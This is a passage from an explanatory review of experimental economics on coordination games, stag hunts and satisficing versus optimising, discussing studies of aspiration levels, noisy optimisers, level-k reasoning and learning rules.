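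These experiments suggest that private doubts about payoffs often make coordination a little harder, but much less reliably than the theory implies. They also suggest that people reach their thresholds without the long chain of reasoning that the theory uses. Subjects' written comments in the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues showed no sign of this reasoning, and the subjects seem to have learned to play safe by getting nothing when they took the risk. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games with different kinds of player, where the full reasoning and Morris and Shin's short cut lead to different choices. The short cut, which treats every share of others taking the risk as equally likely, predicted individual choices better.

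People may also rely on private information when they should ignore it. Suppose two players earn money only for giving the same answer, and each sees a public hint and a private one. They would always match if both repeated the public hint. A working paper that Heinemann co-wrote reports that subjects in a pure coordination game still used their private hints, which prevented them from coordinating fully.

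### When everyone faces the same lottery

Players who agree on the probabilities of a payoff and care only about its average should play as if they would receive that average for certain. Few experiments test this directly, for example by comparing a stag hunt in which the stag is worth 4 for certain with one in which it is worth 8 or 0 with equal probability. The closest evidence comes from a payment method that experimenters introduced for a different reason.

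Some experiments pay players in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of money. Two players who hunt stag together might each get a 40 per cent chance of the prize, while a player who hunts hare gets a 30 per cent chance and one who hunts stag alone gets no chance. This is meant to make subjects neutral towards risk, since someone who wants the prize should maximise the chance of getting it. But it also turns every payoff above zero into a lottery with known odds. Dal Bó and colleagues paid subjects this way in some of their new sessions, and it made no difference to how they played. Three of the eight earlier experiments had also used tickets, and the share of stag hunters in those was about the same as in the others, after allowing for differences in payoffs.

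We would expect this of players who compare average payoffs. It is harder to explain if players rank actions by the payoff they can count on with 90 per cent confidence, because they would then value a 40 per cent chance and a 30 per cent chance equally, at zero. But in these games hare was a lottery too, and someone might accept a risky stag when there is no safe alternative yet refuse it when hare is certain. An experiment with a certain hare and a stag of varying risk would be a much better test of satisficing.

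What players know about each other's payoffs and information can also affect how well they coordinate. *Supplementary information to the paper, "Knowing Me, Knowing You"*, by Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment by Nick Feltovich and Sobei Oda in which subjects had incomplete information about the payoffs. Fixed pairs often coordinated more, and more quickly, than people whose partners kept changing. In recent work on projects that succeed only if a group contributes enough, Stangenberg and Xu found that people cooperated more when they could see who was gathering information. They attribute this to the visibility itself as well as to what people learned.

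### Asking people what would satisfy them

In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) asked participants directly for their aspiration levels, which none of the experiments above measured. In each of 24 rounds, 128 students in Jena played the owners of competing firms, in pairs that kept changing. The price was D minus the total amount the two firms sold, and D was equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48. For each value of D, every student chose how much to sell, predicted the rival's sales and named a profit they would find satisfactory.

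Suppose D is 24 and a student plans to sell 10 units, expects the rival to sell 8 and wants a profit of 62. Her plan would earn only (24 − 10 − 8) × 10 = 60. She can lower her aspiration to 60, sell 8 units instead and make 64, or decide that the rival will probably sell only 7. For the first 12 rounds, the computer made students revise their figures until each aspiration was achievable.

Just over three-quarters of the figures passed at the first attempt. When figures failed, 66 per cent of the changes students made were to aspirations, and about 17 per cent each were to sales and predictions. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that lowering an aspiration takes less thought than reconsidering the market. Simon also expected people to search for better options, but these students did little searching.

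In each of the last 12 rounds, more than 60 per cent of the students met their aspirations for all three values of D, although they no longer had to. Nearly half did so consistently for at least the last nine rounds, and 11 per cent never did. Far fewer optimised exactly. Only about one in ten chose the best reply to their own predictions for every value of D, and about 3 per cent also aspired to the full profit from that reply.

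These results support satisficing less than they seem to. Any plan is satisfactory if the aspiration is low enough, and 70 per cent of the satisficing students named profits below what their own plans would yield for every value of D. They had good reason to aim low, because when the experimenters paid them by their aspirations, they earned the highest aspiration that their actual profit covered. A student who was unsure what her rival would do might therefore have maximised her expected earnings by naming a lower profit. In a follow-up with three firms, where students could state several predictions and so had less need for caution, about 77 per cent still named at least one profit lower than they could expect. But in the later rounds of the original experiment, when students saw on the computer that an aspiration was out of reach, they changed something only about 11 per cent of the time.

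Exact best replies were rare, but that is also weak evidence against optimising. In this market, selling d units more or less than the best amount reduces profit by d². The student who sold 10 units instead of 8 would have lost only 4 out of 64. If she had expected her rival to sell 7, her best reply would have been 8.5 units, but the rules allowed only whole numbers. Students who tried to maximise profit but did the sums roughly would often have missed the exact answer without losing much.

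### Why choices alone rarely separate the theories

Economists often model such people as noisy optimisers, who usually choose the action with the highest expected payoff but make more mistakes when they lose less by them. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, object that this makes people implausibly rational about their errors, since they would have to know roughly how much they lose by each one. Still, the model fits the three stag hunts of Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck well. A noisy optimiser who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action will hunt stag least often in the first game, where doing so lowers the expected payoff by 15, and most often in the last, where it lowers it by only 4.5.

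Satisficing can explain much the same result. Suppose both hunters have an aspiration level of 30. In the first game, hunters who take hare get 35 or 40, so they are always satisfied and stay with it. In the other two games, hunters who both take hare get only 20 or 12, so they keep searching until they share a stag.

Level-k reasoning, in which players think ahead from a starting guess about what the other player will do, could also explain the 11-20 results, and it is even more flexible here. If the guess is that the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, players at every level above zero choose hare in all three games. If the guess is that the partner will go for the highest payoff, they all choose stag.

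Observing how people learn doesn't necessarily show whether they are optimising or satisficing. Suppose a player thinks stag is worth 4 and hare is worth 3, and always chooses the action he thinks is worth more. After each round, he moves his estimate for that action 30 per cent of the way towards what he received. If he hunts stag alone and gets 0, his estimate for stag falls to 2.8 and he switches to hare. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 3 might also switch, because 0 is below that level.

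Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, tested a maximising rule of this kind on data from 12 games, most of which people had played for well over 100 rounds. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had already explained the same data well with a rule that doesn't maximise, and only makes actions more likely after they have paid off. The maximising rule fitted at least as well, so a rule can predict people's choices well without establishing whether they were trying to maximise anything.

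Many of the subjects Heinemann and colleagues questioned said that they took the risk whenever it paid some fixed amount more than the safe option, such as 10 or 20, and that they adjusted this amount with experience. That sounds like an aspiration level. But the thresholds in the sessions where everyone knew Y also fit subjects who choose the best reply to a belief that each of the others has a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. Heinemann and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair test, because they chose the figure of two-thirds after seeing the data.

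Adding the same amount to every payoff would separate the theories better. If we add 25 to all the payoffs in the last of the three stag hunts, the differences between actions stay the same, so a noisy optimiser who cares only about the average payoff should play as before. But two hunters who both take hare now get 37 each instead of 12, which is enough for someone with an aspiration level of 30. A player might raise his aspiration level by 25 after seeing the new payoffs, so the experimenter would have to measure aspiration levels too.

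Di Cagno and colleagues measured satisficing in an experiment where 298 people made risky investments on their own. Some participants had to say what chance of a prize they wanted if the investment succeeded and what chance they wanted if it failed. If their choice could deliver the chance they had named, they received that chance, and otherwise they received none. This gave them a reason to aim as high as they could. Suppose someone could be certain of the prize if the investment succeeds and have a 74 per cent chance if it fails, but asks for only 90 and 60 per cent. He is satisficing, and we can see how much he has given up. Other participants faced the same choices without being asked what chances they wanted, so the experimenters could check whether asking changed people's behaviour.

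In a game, the experimenter also has to know what a player expects the others to do. Szkup and Trevino asked their subjects, but it is simpler to have subjects play against a computer that hunts stag with a stated probability. If that probability is 90 per cent, stag in the original game pays 3.6 on average and hare pays 3. A subject who still chooses hare may dislike risk or may be content with 3. Paying subjects in lottery tickets for a prize would make dislike of risk a less likely explanation. Recording which payoffs they look at, and when they stop looking, would give evidence about whether they are content with 3, because a satisficer who sees the 3 first has no need to look up what stag pays.
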